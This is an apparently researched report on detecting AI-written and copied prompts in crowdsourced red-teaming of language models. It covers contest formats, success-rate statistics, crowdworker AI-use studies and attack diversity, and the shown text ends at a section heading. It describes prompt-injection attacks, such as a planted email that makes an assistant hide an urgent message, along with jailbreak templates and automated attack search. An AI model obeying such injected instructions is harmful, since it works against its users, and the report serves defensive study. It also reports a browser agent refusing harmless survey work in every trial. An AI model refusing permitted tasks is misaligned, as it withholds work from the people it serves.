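# Detecting AI-Written and Copied Prompts in Crowdsourced Red-Teaming

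## How crowdsourced red-teaming works, and what counts as AI help or copying

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone malicious does. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, describe how the practice spread from the military to computer security and then to AI. When the target is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the attack is usually text. A red-teamer writes an adversarial prompt, which is an input intended to make the model break its rules or its user's instructions, and then checks the response.

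In crowdsourced red-teaming, an organiser pays or invites many people, often strangers, in the hope that they will try different things. Organisers use a crowd mainly because nobody can list in advance every input that might work. Some red-teamers undermine this by having a language model write their prompts or by submitting prompts they took from other people or the web. How much damage this does depends on the format of the exercise and what the organiser wants from it.

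### Three formats

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic paid crowd task, run at the AI company Anthropic. The team recruited 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told workers to "make the AI behave badly", to be creative and to avoid obvious profanity. Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The team collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 people.

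Paying workers per completed set rewards speed. Some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for an insulting term, changing only the target and the term's first letter. Ganguli and colleagues considered this low-quality data and attributed it to how workers earn money on the platform. Their paper appeared two months before ChatGPT, so workers were mass-producing prompts before chatbots were easy to access.

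Prize competitions pay for successful attacks instead. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that hosts public red-teaming events. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded some 62,000 times. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and human experts from a government institute could hear appeals. Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge that Google researchers and several universities launched in 2023, let anyone register and offered a place on a leaderboard and a chance to publish rather than cash.

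The bug bounty comes from software security, where a company pays outsiders who report flaws in a product already in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty on indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent acts on it against its user's wishes. The targets were "production agent harnesses", the software through which customers run such agents. Bug bounties are not sharply distinct from prize competitions. Gray Swan runs this event too, and the event's official name contains both "challenge" and "bug bounty".

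Details vary widely within each format. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Human red-teamers worked for between thirty minutes and two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert. The review sorts instructions along thirteen dimensions, including length, worked examples, incentives and activity guidelines. Red-teamers' use of language models is not a separate dimension, although competitions differ in what they allow.

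### One submission from start to finish

Adversarial Nibbler is a convenient example because its prompts are harmless to read. Participants look for prompts that seem safe but make a text-to-image model produce an unsafe image. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process.

Suppose a red-teamer reads the instructions and types "sleeping horse in ketchup", one of the organisers' own examples. The site returns up to twelve pictures from several models, shuffled and unlabelled. If none is unsafe, she changes the wording and tries again. The site saves every try as an attempt. Eventually one picture shows what looks like a dead horse in a pool of blood. She selects it and answers four questions: what kind of trick the prompt used, how to reword the prompt to describe the picture honestly ("dead horse in blood"), what type of harm the picture shows, and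 whether it targets an identity group. Then she presses "Submit", and the attempt becomes a submission.

Five trained raters now judge the entry. Each rater who finds the prompt safe and the picture unsafe adds 0.2 points, so an entry can earn from 0 to 1. Her total is then multiplied by a creativity score based on how widely her prompts vary in meaning and kind of failure. Her reward is a higher place on the leaderboard. In Anthropic's crowd task, the same effort would have counted towards a fixed fee, and in a Gray Swan contest, a success would have moved her closer to a cash prize.

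The first round yielded a dataset of 1,518 submitted prompt-and-picture pairs from 88 people, with about 1,240 distinct prompts among them, plus some 12,000 distinct prompts that people had tried. One person tried 7,161 prompts and submitted 566 pairs, around 37% of the total. To keep that person's habits from skewing the results, Quaye and colleagues analysed random samples of 143 of those 566 pairs. They also removed repeated prompts when they studied only the text.

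The attack success rate, the share of tries that a judge counts as having made the model misbehave, depends on whether attempts or submissions are counted as tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% over attempts and 12.8% over submissions. The paper reports the rate over attempts.

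### What organisers do with the results

Who wrote a prompt hardly matters for finding faults. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios, a planted marketing email is meant to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. If this works, the developer has found a real fault, whether the wording came from a person, a chatbot or a forum post. But when participants use the same source, the organiser may pay twice for one fault, and other faults may go unnoticed.

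Estimates of how often a model fails are easier to distort, because the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. One red-teamer's finding should not make another's more likely through a shared source. If forty people paste the same forum prompt and it works, the organiser counts one finding as forty successes, which inflates the rate. A script that sends thousands of weak prompts lowers the rate by adding to the number of attempts. The rate can also reflect some participants' success more than others'. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants probably had an outsized influence on their results, and that people could reuse a strategy that worked on one model against the next.

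Organisers also use the results to train defences. Ganguli and colleagues took the pairs of replies from their conversations and trained a second model to score how harmless a reply is. They then used those scores to choose among the assistant's draft replies or to train the assistant further. The scoring model was trained on workers' choices between two replies, so a machine-written prompt followed by a careful human choice would probably still have been somewhat useful. A thousand near-duplicates, prompts that differ only in small changes of wording or format, would have been much less useful, because training needs diverse prompts, which differ in wording, strategy or the fault they expose.

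A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models, including later ones. Zou and colleagues built theirs from up to five strong attacks for each pairing of model and target behaviour, 4,700 in all. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine per pairing, 2,679 in all. Prompts taken from public sources do the most harm to a benchmark. If a prompt has circulated on the web for a year, developers may have trained against it, and a new model may score well only because its training included the prompt. Capping the number of attacks per pairing does not guarantee variety. Among the successful attacks in their contest, Zou and colleagues found clusters built on nearly identical templates, each cluster spanning at least five target behaviours.

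The 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed built red-teaming datasets by writing prompts from scratch, repurposing existing ones and drawing on people's conversations with models. Reusing a prompt is a problem only when the organiser believes it is new.

### What "AI use" and "copying" run together

The question "Did you use AI?" is ambiguous, because a yes could mean several different things. Accusations of copying are ambiguous too. Harmless image prompts are enough to tell the cases apart.

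| What the red-teamer does | Harmless example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Translates or edits with a model | Writes "child playing with ketchup on the floor" in Yoruba and has a model put it into English | AI-assisted prompt |
| Brainstorms with a model | Asks a chatbot for ten red foods, picks beetroot soup, and writes "sleeping horse in beetroot soup" unaided | AI-assisted prompt |
| Has a model draft the prompt | Asks for a one-line caption about a horse napping in tomato sauce and pastes in the answer | AI-generated prompt |
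| Sends by script | Writes "sleeping ___ in ketchup" and runs a program that fills in fifty animals and sends each version | Automated submission |
| Copies another participant | Sees "sleeping horse in ketchup" in the contest's chat group and enters "a horse sleeping in ketchup" | Copied submission (here also a near-duplicate) |
| Copies from a public collection | Finds "person swimming with sharks in red water" in a published write-up and enters it in a later round | Copied submission |
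| Resubmits an old entry | Enters "sleeping horse in ketchup" again a week later, with a full stop at the end | Copied submission |

The shark prompt is a mild stand-in for public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its rules.

AI help ranges from translation to brainstorming to drafting, and a prompt counts as AI-generated rather than AI-assisted when most of its wording came from a model. If someone writes a rough version, has a model rewrite every sentence and then changes three words back, the prompt falls near the middle of that range, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about the label.

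An English-only exercise that treats machine translation as cheating could shut out the people it most needs. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a second round that the organisers took to sub-Saharan Africa because the first had drawn no participants from the continent. Of the 111 participants in the second round, 83 came from the region, and some wrote prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa or Swahili. They knew words and associations that the first crowd had missed.

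Sending prompts by script, writing them with AI and copying them are separate acts, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. A person can write every word of a template and have a program send it, while someone else pastes in chatbot output by hand. A red-teamer might also do all three by copying a rival's prompt, having a model reword it and sending fifty versions by script.

Resubmitting a prompt can be legitimate. Trying the same text on a second model is the usual way to learn whether a fault is widespread. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when the text, model and target behaviour were all the same.

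### Provenance and validity

A doubtful submission raises questions about its provenance (who or what wrote the prompt, and from which sources) and its validity (whether the prompt really made the model misbehave). AI use is hard to police mainly because a submission can be acceptable on one count and not the other.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, showed early on that machine-written prompts can expose real faults. They had one language model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out the bad answers. The chatbot talked offensively about certain groups of people, gave out personal and hospital phone numbers as its own contact details, and leaked private training data. DeepMind (2022), the laboratory behind the work, offered the method as a complement to paid human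 testers, whose cost limits both the number and the diversity of the failures they find. By contrast, people produced the fill-in-the-blank insults in Anthropic's data, which were of little use. Developers and organisers therefore can't infer whether a submission exposes a fault from whether a person or a machine wrote it, or vice versa.

Validity is hard enough to judge on its own. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In Adversarial Nibbler, participants labelled 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the five raters applied that label to only three. Automated judges also disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on the same 520 responses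 from one model. One judge gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator gave 5.0%.

Tests for AI-written or copied submissions make errors, and how often their flags are right depends on three rates. The detection rate is the share of AI-written or copied submissions that a test flags. If 100 submissions are AI-written and the test flags 80 of them, the detection rate is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest submissions that the test wrongly flags, so 5 flags among 100 honest submissions make a rate of 5%. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are AI-written or copied. When it is low, even a test with a low false positive rate can flag more honest submissions than dishonest ones.

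## Why red-teamers use language models, and how common it is

The share of AI-written submissions probably varies a lot between exercises, because people use language models for several reasons and the format of an exercise affects how strongly each reason applies. Most of the evidence comes from paid surveys and writing tasks, where researchers have tried to measure AI use since 2023.

### Reasons for using a model

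Workers who are paid a fixed fee per item could raise their hourly pay by using a chatbot to work faster. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowdworkers $1 for a short summary and expected the task to take about four minutes. A worker who used a chatbot to finish in one minute would have earned four times as much per hour.

It is less clear that workers save time this way. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran surveys about drones and privacy and recorded how long people took. The median was about ten minutes for suspected AI users and six for everyone else. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users were faster. Doubling the survey's length should have made a shortcut more tempting, but it didn't increase suspected use, though comparing two groups of 50 people would miss a small effect.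 Some workers may just want to think less, even if the job takes as long.

Prizes work differently, because a prompt that fails usually earns nothing. A contest that rewards speed or the number of breaks, as Gray Swan's did, gives people a reason to have a model produce many candidates quickly. Other scoring rules give people less reason to use one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a top prize of $8,000, plus $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. A successful prompt scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads. Chatbots tend to be wordy. In answers to one of Xu and Malkin's open questions, suspected AI users wrote a median of 31 words and other people 12. Pasting in a chatbot's draft would therefore have lost points, although asking a chatbot to shorten a working prompt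 might have gained some.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed users of Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic studies. The most common reason for using AI was needing help to express one's thoughts, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article about the study from Stanford's business school. People writing in a second language would want this help, but so would many native speakers, so the finding only weakly supports the second-language explanation. Red-teamers who speak only English may also need help writing in other languages. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model can be safe in a single language and still fail when a sentence mixes several, which these red-teamers couldn't test without help.

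Red-teamers also run out of ideas, which gives them a good reason to ask a chatbot for more. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied Crucible, a public site where people try to break protected language models in a series of puzzles. About 41% of its 1,674 users never solved one. Professionals also use models to come up with prompts. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues gave a model a list of risk categories and had it write prompts for each, because this covered more topics than human writers had. He kept human-written prompts in the dataset as well, since he found them more nuanced. Zulkey reports that many of the AI users in the Prolific survey turned to a chatbot when they found the instructions unclear.

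Red-teamers may use language models to distance themselves from distressing content, but the evidence for this is weak. Someone trying to elicit hate speech may have to spend an afternoon writing it. A model could draft the prompts instead, though the red-teamer would still have to read the replies. Studies of medical summaries and drone surveys can't show how often people use AI for this purpose.

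Finally, some people expect a model to write better attacks than they could. One of the interviewed practitioners defined red-teaming as using one language model to attack another. Researchers have studied whether AI help improves the results in different settings from those where they studied how many people use it.

### How often crowdworkers use models

The best-known estimate, 33–46%, is now mainly of historical interest. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL reran an older Mechanical Turk task in which workers condensed medical journal abstracts to about 100 words. The researchers chose this task partly because it was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

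GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, recognised only six of ten summaries the team had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. Their examples of human writing were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the earlier study, which predated ChatGPT. For examples of machine writing, they gave ChatGPT the task's instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time on examples it hadn't seen.

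The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being machine-written, so the estimate depends on the cut-off. Twenty-one summaries (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The 33–46% range comes from these two cut-offs and doesn't include sampling error. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

Records of keystrokes and pastes gave the estimate some support. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human at the stricter cut-off. For another 13 summaries, workers had pasted text that barely overlapped with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of these as machine-written. This is reasonable evidence that many workers used ChatGPT for this task in mid-2023, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it for tasks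 that are harder to hand to a chatbot.

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants reported using a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. Zulkey reports that about 800 people took part, and that the researchers promised them that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. According to Zulkey, about a quarter said they sometimes used AI, and fewer than 10% said they used it very frequently. The 34% includes people who used a chatbot for as few as one survey in fifty, so the share of AI-written answers was probably lower.

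Xu and Malkin made the most recent measurement of behaviour, in July and August 2025. They posted the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and flagged anyone who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, such as copying a question and later pasting in a long passage from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

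The researchers could not confirm who had used a model, and the Mechanical Turk figure is especially hard to interpret. About 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination, and some participants who reported using AI may have been clicking at random. The figure is good evidence that Mechanical Turk data had become unreliable, but AI use may be only part of the problem.

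The 8% and 34% figures from Prolific are consistent because the first counts people who seemed to use a model in a single short survey, and the second counts people who said they used one for surveys in general. People may also be more willing to admit to a habit than to a particular instance. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, the flags picked out five of the 150 Prolific participants, but none of the 150 admitted using AI, even though they were promised that their answer wouldn't affect their pay.

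*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen AI use. This figure counts researchers who noticed AI use, whether in one answer or a thousand, and some of the other 56 may have missed it. Among those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen it, perhaps because they had run more studies. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

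The 44 researchers had mostly relied on impressions. For instance, 28 of them took unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, which is hard to reconcile with the timings Xu and Malkin recorded. Judging by speed may wrongly flag workers who are merely careless and miss AI users who work slowly.

### Would red-teamers use models more or less?

These figures all come from summaries and surveys, and none concerns adversarial prompts. No known study directly measures how common AI-written prompts are in crowdsourced red-teaming. The closest figure comes from Mulla and colleagues, who examined each user's work on each Crucible puzzle and judged that about 5% of these cases involved automation. But a script can send human-written prompts and a person can paste in machine-written ones, so the rate of AI-written prompts on Crucible could be well above or below 5%.

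AI use is probably more common in red-teaming than in surveys. Contest participants are often technical people who already use language models, and a prize of several thousand dollars justifies more preparation than a survey that pays $1.25. Where organisers recruit also matters. An organiser who used Mechanical Turk today, as Anthropic did for its crowd task, might get far more AI use than one who recruited on Prolific.

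Refusals could lower the rate, because developers train commercial chatbots to turn down harmful requests, and a request for an attack can look like one. Chatbots may even refuse harmless work if the context shows that a human is supposed to do it. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three browser agents, AI programs that operate a web browser for their user, to fill in the drone survey. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 trials, after concluding from the consent form that the survey needed authentic human answers. Perplexity's agent completed the basic version every time it was simply asked to fill it in.

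But refusals are far from a complete barrier. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, to write attacks for their experiments. How often a model refuses probably depends on the subject. A chatbot may well decline to write threats, but it has no reason to decline a caption about a horse napping in tomato sauce, which could be a good entry in Adversarial Nibbler.

How red-teamers are paid may affect their use of AI more than refusals do. Survey participants usually get their money even if a chatbot wrote a bland answer, and so do red-teamers on a fixed fee, like Anthropic's. In a prize contest, a bland prompt earns nothing, so participants have little reason to paste in whatever a chatbot produces, and their AI use should depend more on whether it helps them win. The survey figures are therefore most relevant to fixed-fee tasks and least relevant to contests.

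### Do AI attacks work better?

In 2025, the best evidence favoured people over automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using several automated attacks and a contest with more than 500 participants. The contest and one automated attack had 29 scenarios in common, all involving indirect prompt injection and each pairing a defence with a particular model.

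The automated attack searched by trial and error. A language model read a sample of earlier attempts, along with their scores and the target's responses, and wrote new variants. The program tried these on the target, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and promising variants went into the next round. With up to 800 tries per scenario, the search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

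That comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if anyone broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare the search with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A typical participant therefore probably wouldn't have beaten the search, although the crowd as a whole did.

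In Mulla and colleagues' Crucible data, cases with automation ended in a solution 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for purely manual ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nasr and colleagues' result, because the two studies compare different things. Nasr and colleagues compared a program with a pooled crowd, while Mulla and colleagues compared people who used scripts with people who didn't, and more than half of the automated cases also included work by hand. People who can write a script are probably more skilled and persistent to begin with, so the scripts may explain only part of the difference. Trying many variations systematically also works well on many Crucible puzzles, and scripts are suited to that.

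Neither study tested the simplest kind of AI help, in which someone asks a chatbot for an attack and submits the answer. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) came closer in *GPT-Red*. They took scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, removed the human-written attacks and had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's average success rate was about the same as the human participants' when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and significantly higher when it could test and revise its attacks.

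GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models, did better still. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The human figure is low partly because Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, which include weak attempts by beginners, whereas the 100% in the 2025 study counts only the crowd's best attempt at each scenario. They also caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may find kinds of attack it wouldn't try.

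Contest participants can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal. They can use a general-purpose model, but the likely benefit depends on their skill. A chatbot's first draft that performs about as well as the average human attack would help a beginner but do little for a leading competitor. To get the larger gains, a participant would have to give the model the target's responses and have it revise the attack, either with a script or by pasting the replies in by hand.

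## How AI help changes the variety of attacks

A chatbot can improve one person's prompts while making a crowd's prompts more alike. Suppose forty people enter Adversarial Nibbler and want harmless foods that look like blood. Working alone, each might think of three. Most would think of ketchup, but one might add hibiscus tea and another a palm-oil stew from home, so the group could end up with thirty foods. Now suppose each person asks a chatbot for ten red foods. Everyone has more ideas, but most people get roughly the same ten, and the group's total might drop to fifteen.

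The lists overlap because a language model usually picks a likely next word, so similar requests tend to get similar answers. Developers then train chatbots on people's ratings, which can favour a few popular kinds of answer even more. Participants also choose from a small number of chatbots, whose developers probably use much of the same training text.

AI help may make a group's attacks less varied, depending on how participants use the chatbot and what kind of variety the organiser cares about. Participants can avoid this by asking unusual questions or rejecting the obvious suggestions.

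### Wording, strategy and faults

Prompts can differ in wording, in strategy or in the fault they expose, and variety of one kind doesn't guarantee variety of another. For example, the near-identical templates in the 2025 Gray Swan contest exposed several faults, while a hundred differently worded image prompts might all rely on red food that looks like blood.

The usual measure of variety in wording is 1 minus Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU is a score for how many words or phrases the prompts share. Versions differ. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), a paper on automated red-teaming, averages over sequences of one to five words, while other studies count only single words. For prompts of equal length, the single-word version is easy to work out by hand. Take the share of words that each pair of prompts has in common, average over all pairs and subtract the result from 1. For *n* prompts, where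 $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of prompts *i* and *j*:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

Each pair in the first row below shares three of its four words, so every similarity is 0.75 and the diversity score is 0.25.

| Three prompts | 1 minus Self-BLEU | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| "sleeping horse in ketchup", "sleeping dog in ketchup", "sleeping cat in ketchup" | 0.25 | One: red food that looks like blood |
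| "sleeping horse in ketchup", "dog napping on jam", "dozing cat, tomato puddle" | 1.00 | One: red food that looks like blood |
| "sleeping horse in ketchup", "sleeping dog in ketchup", "sleeping horse, no blood" | 0.50 | Two: red food, and naming what to leave out |

Rewording raises the score from 0.25 to the maximum without adding a strategy. The last set scores only 0.50, even though it adds the strategy of telling an image model to omit something, which models sometimes draw anyway. If an organiser paid people according to this score, they could therefore earn more by having a chatbot paraphrase their prompts.

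Embedding distance is less sensitive to wording. A program turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, which researchers can use as $s_{ij}$ in the same formula, is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The jam and ketchup prompts would probably be fairly similar by this measure, even though they share no words.

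However, embeddings also pick up topic and style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared language models' answers to open-ended requests. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same request had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. High similarity among red-teaming prompts may therefore mean only that everyone was working on the same task.

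Researchers measure strategy more directly by sorting prompts into categories, or having a program cluster similar ones, and counting the results. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which describes an automated red-teaming method, lists attack styles such as role play, hypotheticals and emotional manipulation. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) arranges attack styles and kinds of harm in a grid and reports coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one prompt. With six styles and ten kinds of harm, prompts in 15 of the 60 cells would give 25% coverage.

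Coverage is the same whether a cell holds one prompt or a thousand. An "effective number" of strategies also reflects how common each one is. Two equally common strategies count as 2, but a 90–10 split counts as only about 1.4. Both measures depend on the list of categories, so a new kind of attack may end up in an old category or under "other".

The variety of faults that prompts expose matters most to developers, but it is the hardest kind of variety to measure because someone has to decide which prompts worked and whether two successes have the same cause. Most of the research measures variety in wording or embeddings instead.

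### Personas in automated red-teaming

The most detailed red-teaming results come from *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University. It builds on RainbowPlus, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites harmful requests from a public test set, using different attack styles and kinds of harm. *PersonaTeaming* adds personas, short descriptions of imaginary people that the model draws on when rewriting.

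Some runs used one fixed persona, either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. In others, a model wrote a new persona to suit the prompt, scored how well it fitted and kept it if it scored at least as high as the current one. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged the results. The averages below cover six target models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, all now old. Diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, calculated on single words.

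| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Fixed expert: political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Fixed expert: historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Fixed user: stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Fixed user: yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist, who moves requests into earlier eras, raised the success rate by 68%, while diversity fell from 0.592 to 0.580. That drop could easily be due to chance, since the diversity scores for the fixed experts had a standard deviation above 0.08. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work that tested only GPT-4o, found a clearer drop, with the two fixed experts lowering diversity from 0.61 to 0.49 and 0.51.

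The researchers' explanation is that prompts written with the same persona share elements of it. For example, prompts written with the strategist persona repeatedly mention political campaigns. Something similar could happen in a crowd if an instruction for generating attacks with a chatbot spread through the contest's chat group and everyone used it.

Generated experts improved on the baseline in both success and variety, so higher success doesn't have to mean less variety. But a new persona brings new vocabulary whether or not it brings a new strategy, and the diversity score doesn't separate the two. The evidence on strategy is weaker. Deng and colleagues listed the words most typical of successful prompts. The baseline's words mostly pointed to historical scenarios, while those for generated experts, such as "narrative", "laws" and "outsiders", suggested a wider mix.

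Rewarding success alone can also make attacks less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one model to attack another and rewarded it only for attacks that worked. Over three runs of 24 updates each, the success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The spread of attacks on a given target behaviour, measured by embedding distance, fell to 61% to 63% of its original level. The decline wasn't steady, and in two runs the spread grew at first.

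Prize contests reward success, so participants may settle on the same effective attacks even if nobody uses a chatbot. The right comparison for an AI-assisted crowd is therefore a real crowd without AI, whose members may also copy each other and reuse templates, rather than people who think independently.

### New to one person, or new to the group

Deng and colleagues also gave a persona tool to 11 people who test generative AI for a living. The participants first spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand and another ten using fixed categories and attack styles. They then spent half an hour with the tool, which rewrote prompts to match personas the participants had made up and suggested further changes.

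The results surprised all 11 participants, who said they wouldn't have thought of those directions even though they had written the personas themselves. Several used a suggestion as the starting point for an idea it didn't contain. One treated the suggestions like brainstorming ideas for cocktails, useful to see but not to follow strictly. Participants who edited the tool's prompts more had more successful attacks, while those who wrote more personas had fewer, though with 11 people these patterns are only suggestive.

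The study can't show how much of this was due to the personas, because everyone used the three methods in the same order and had already practised by the time they reached the tool. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and acknowledge that most numerical comparisons had too few participants to be informative.

It also can't show whether AI help made the group's attacks more varied, because 11 people could each try a direction that was new to them and all end up with the same one. To find out, the researchers would have had to pool the prompts written with the tool, pool those written by people without it, and compare the diversity of the two pools. The comparison might have favoured the tool, since each participant wrote their own personas.

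Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) came closer to a controlled comparison in *CulturalTeaming*. They recruited 45 people, mostly computer science students, to write multiple-choice questions about cultural customs that language models would get wrong. They randomly assigned some to work with only a model to test their questions on, and others to also have a model draft questions and suggest revisions. The assisted group rated the system's support for their creativity at 4.19 on a five-point scale, and the other group rated it at 3.58. The assisted questions were slightly harder, with nine models answering 51.4% of them correctly on average, compared with 54.3% of the others. They compared the difficulty of the two sets of questions but not their variety.

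No known experiment has given a chatbot to half of a red-teaming crowd and compared how varied the attacks were in each half. The best available substitute is research on how AI help affects the variety of essays, stories and product ideas.

### Indirect evidence from writing

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. With either model, writers could request five suggested continuations at any point and accept or ignore them. The models wrote about a third of the final text in these essays.

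Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and made fewer distinct points than essays written alone. The researchers had a model summarise each essay's points, then grouped similar ones together. At one similarity threshold, 79% of points were unique among essays written alone, 78% with GPT-3 and 74% with InstructGPT. The difference between GPT-3 and working alone could be due to chance. Since people used the two models about equally, the results suggest that training on human feedback, rather than AI help in general, reduced the variety.

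The parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the similarity came mainly from the model's text. If red-teaming works the same way, AI-generated prompts should reduce variety more than prompts people write themselves after asking a chatbot for ideas.

Ideas alone can still have an effect. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and the rest got none. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most.

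But the stories also became more similar. On a 100-point scale, their embedding similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small in absolute terms, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people writing alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI while the group produces a narrower range of stories.

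Other studies mostly agree. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines six experiments from four studies and finds that people working with AI produced less varied ideas than people working alone. The gap was about 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 in five datasets, and the models' ideas were less varied in all five. The gap ranged from small to very large, so we can't predict from these studies how large it would be in a red-teaming contest.

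Red-teaming also differs from story writing in that the target replies. Someone whose first attempt fails can try another approach, and different replies may lead people to try different attacks. The replies may also lead everyone to the same few tricks that work.

### How similar are the models?

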